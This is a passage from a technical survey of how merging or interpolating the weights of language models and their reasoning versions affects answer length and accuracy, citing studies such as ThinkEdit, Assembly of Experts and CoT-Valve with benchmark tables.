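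Dividing the network by function separates the effects more clearly. Leaving the feed-forward blocks at Instruct values cut explicit thinking from 99.95% to 0.68%. Leaving the attention blocks at Instruct values hardly changed explicit thinking but lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 71.5%. The test shows that the thinking marker and part of the accuracy depend on different parts of this weight difference. Wu and colleagues further conclude that feed-forward blocks make the model think in steps and attention supplies the knowledge to think correctly. That goes beyond the evidence, because the marker is only one token and, as the IFEval example showed, a model can deliberate without it.

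Length and accuracy separate similarly in a much larger model. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) mixed the reasoning model R1 with the more direct V3-0324, both descendants of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights. Each later layer has 256 routed experts, which are small feed-forward blocks, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. A mix that took only the routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324 scored about as well as R1 on their tests, with about 40% fewer tokens. Much of R1's extra length therefore depends on changes outside the routed experts, while its accuracy mostly does not. When they mixed all the weights, responses usually contained the closing marker once R1's share reached 0.504.

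Lan and colleagues argue that reasoning can't be local at all. The Qwen3-4B siblings differ by 7.9% of the weights' norm, and the difference is spread over nearly all weights. When Lan and colleagues deleted a random half of the differences and doubled the rest, the model lost almost all its language ability. But this edit moves every weight away from its Thinking value by exactly the amount the siblings differ at that weight, so the collapse may only mean that a random error of that size breaks the network. Copying over the weights with the largest differences, without doubling anything, gave working models.

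### Reasoning that is too short

Reasoning models sometimes have the opposite fault. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, noticed that three models trained on R1's outputs did unusually badly when they reasoned only briefly, and looked for the attention heads responsible:

1. Collect the model's answers to 1,000 GSM8K problems, and separate those with over 1,000 tokens of reasoning from those with under 100.
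2. In each layer, subtract the average internal state for short reasoning from the average for long reasoning. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction v.
3. Rank the heads by how strongly their output points along −v during short reasoning, and select the top 2%.
4. Replace each selected head's output weights W with W(I − vvᵀ), so that the head can no longer write anything along v.

The edit changes 0.1% of the weights, and most of the selected heads are in the middle layers. For the Llama version, GSM8K accuracy rose from 82.3% to 89.0%. On the hardest maths problems, the shortest 5% of answers grew from 618 to 791 tokens of reasoning, and their accuracy rose from 79% to 96%. These answers may come from different questions before and after the edit. Average length over all answers changed little, by +3.5%, +3.6% and −6.7% in the three models.

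Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on average over three models and five tests. The smallest model's 18-point gain on elementary maths accounts for nearly half of that. On that test, the unedited model had sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format, so some of the gain comes from better instruction following.

Sun, Yan and Weng also added or subtracted a small multiple of v in every layer while the model ran. Shortening the reasoning consistently lowered accuracy. Lengthening it raised accuracy on GSM8K by up to 10 points in the Llama model, lowered it by about 10 points in the smallest model, and didn't reliably help on hard problems. So the length of the reasoning has some causal effect on accuracy.

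ThinkEdit uses no weights from an earlier checkpoint, so the longer reasoning it produces can't have been imported from one. Without that comparison, it can identify heads that write a "short" signal but can't show which weights training changed to put the signal there. Those heads may have behaved that way before the reasoning training, and restoring only them to their earlier values would test this. ThinkEdit's result is also compatible with the small effect of attention on the closing marker in Qwen, because a head can influence how long a model reasons without determining whether the model labels the reasoning passage.

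### From a base model to its reasoning version

Some pairs do consist of a model and its own base. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning text from R1, so here the coefficient is α again. Yang, Si and colleagues measured accuracy and length at three points between them:

| α | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.3% | 1,007 | 20.0% | 1,470 |
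| 0.3 | 85.5% | 379 | 23.3% | 3,459 |
| 0.5 | 91.9% | 617 | 20.0% | 15,330 |
| 0.7 | 91.2% | 902 | 36.7% | 18,693 |
| 1 | 89.6% | 1,886 | 43.3% | 17,887 |

On GSM8K, the midpoint is more accurate and gives shorter responses than either end. On AIME, it does worse than choosing between the two checkpoints at random, which would give about 32% accuracy with 9,700 tokens. The same edit to the same delta can therefore suggest that length is easy to separate from accuracy or that the two can't be separated at all, depending on how hard the questions are.

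The size of the loss also depends on the prompt. In *Unlocking Efficient Long-to-Short LLM Reasoning with Model Merging*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave the same base model a few worked examples. It solved 88.9% of GSM8K with 130 tokens, compared with 55.3% with 1,007 tokens without the examples.

*CoT-Valve* (2025) scales the weight update from fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama on long reasoning. Applying half of the update gave 55.7% accuracy with 258 tokens, and applying all of it gave 54.5% with 773. Training only the attention query, key or value weights affected response length less than training only the feed-forward or attention output weights.

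All of these fine-tuned models were trained on reasoning text. There seems to be no published study of how answer length changes as the weights are interpolated from a pre-trained model to its ordinary chat version, though one may well have been overlooked. The Gemma mixtures on which Hu and colleagues measured calibration would be a convenient place to start.

### Model size

Wu, Yao and colleagues merged pairs of models at four sizes. The table compares models merged with TIES, the method that drops small weight changes, with the reasoning model alone. AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

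| Model size | Change in length | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −77% | 69.6% → 64.2% | 20.0% → 10.0% |
| 7B | −52% | 87.4% → 81.8% | 23.3% → 33.3% |
| 14B | −9% | 89.0% → 84.6% | 50.0% → 26.7% |
| 32B | −28% | 89.2% → 87.8% | 60.0% → 43.3% |

At 7B, the merged model matched the reasoning model's average accuracy on six benchmarks with about half the text. Only 30% of its answers used words like "wait" and "double-check", compared with 99% of the reasoning model's, so most of that visible self-checking wasn't needed for the score. The small merged model lost accuracy on hard problems, and the large ones still wrote long answers. Setting the coefficient to 0.3 shortened the 14B model's answers by 59%, but its AIME score fell by 30 points.

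Size may not be the reason. The 1.5B and 7B pairs start from models that Alibaba had already trained heavily on maths, while the larger pairs start from general models. Wu, Yao and colleagues blame the wide gap in maths ability between the two models in each larger pair. The DeepSeek mixture, at 671B, shortened its answers without much loss. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (Xia, 2026) gave each layer its own coefficient and cut the length of the 1.5B model's answers by 93%, with average accuracy about 4 points above an earlier layer-by-layer method.

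Averaging two models' weights can produce a model that performs much worse than either. The 1.5B base and reasoning models each solve about 76% of GSM8K, but their average solved 27% and gave longer responses than either. A model and its descendant therefore don't always have linear mode connectivity. Two 32B reasoning siblings, R1-Distill and QwQ, each solve about 96%, but their average solved 48%. Including their common base in the average raised accuracy to 95%, perhaps because this scales each sibling's weight change from the base by a third instead of a half.

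### A coefficient for each question

Since easy questions need less reasoning, Yang, Si and colleagues choose λ separately for each one. Their method without training asks both models for an immediate answer and measures their confidence, C_I and C_T. It then computes

S = 1 − (C_I + C_T)/2 + |C_I − C_T|

λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S − 0.3)/0.3))

If h is the higher confidence and l the lower, S equals 1 + h/2 − 3l/2, so the lower confidence affects S three times as much as the higher. When both models are certain, λ is 0.27, its minimum. Another version trains a small model to predict which of two coefficients suits a question better, judged by accuracy, with length breaking ties. *QA-Merging* (2026) also adapts the mixture to each question, but merges only selected layers.

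These are the averages over five maths tests for the Qwen3-4B siblings:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens relative to Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | 88.2% | 100% |
| λ = 0.5 for every question | 85.3% | 53% |
| λ = 0.7 for every question | 89.9% | 73% |
| Choosing one of the two models | 88.2% | 81% |
| λ from confidence | 90.7% | 60% |
| λ from the trained predictor | 91.6% | 71% |

The trained predictor beats a fixed λ of 0.7 by 1.7 points, and nearly all of that gain comes from AIME 2025, where the predictor scored 83.3% and the fixed λ scored 75.0%. The Thinking model alone scored 71.7% on those problems, compared with 80.4% when Wu and colleagues tested it with a limit of 80,000 tokens. If a lower limit cut off some of its answers here, part of the apparent gain in accuracy came from finishing within the limit.
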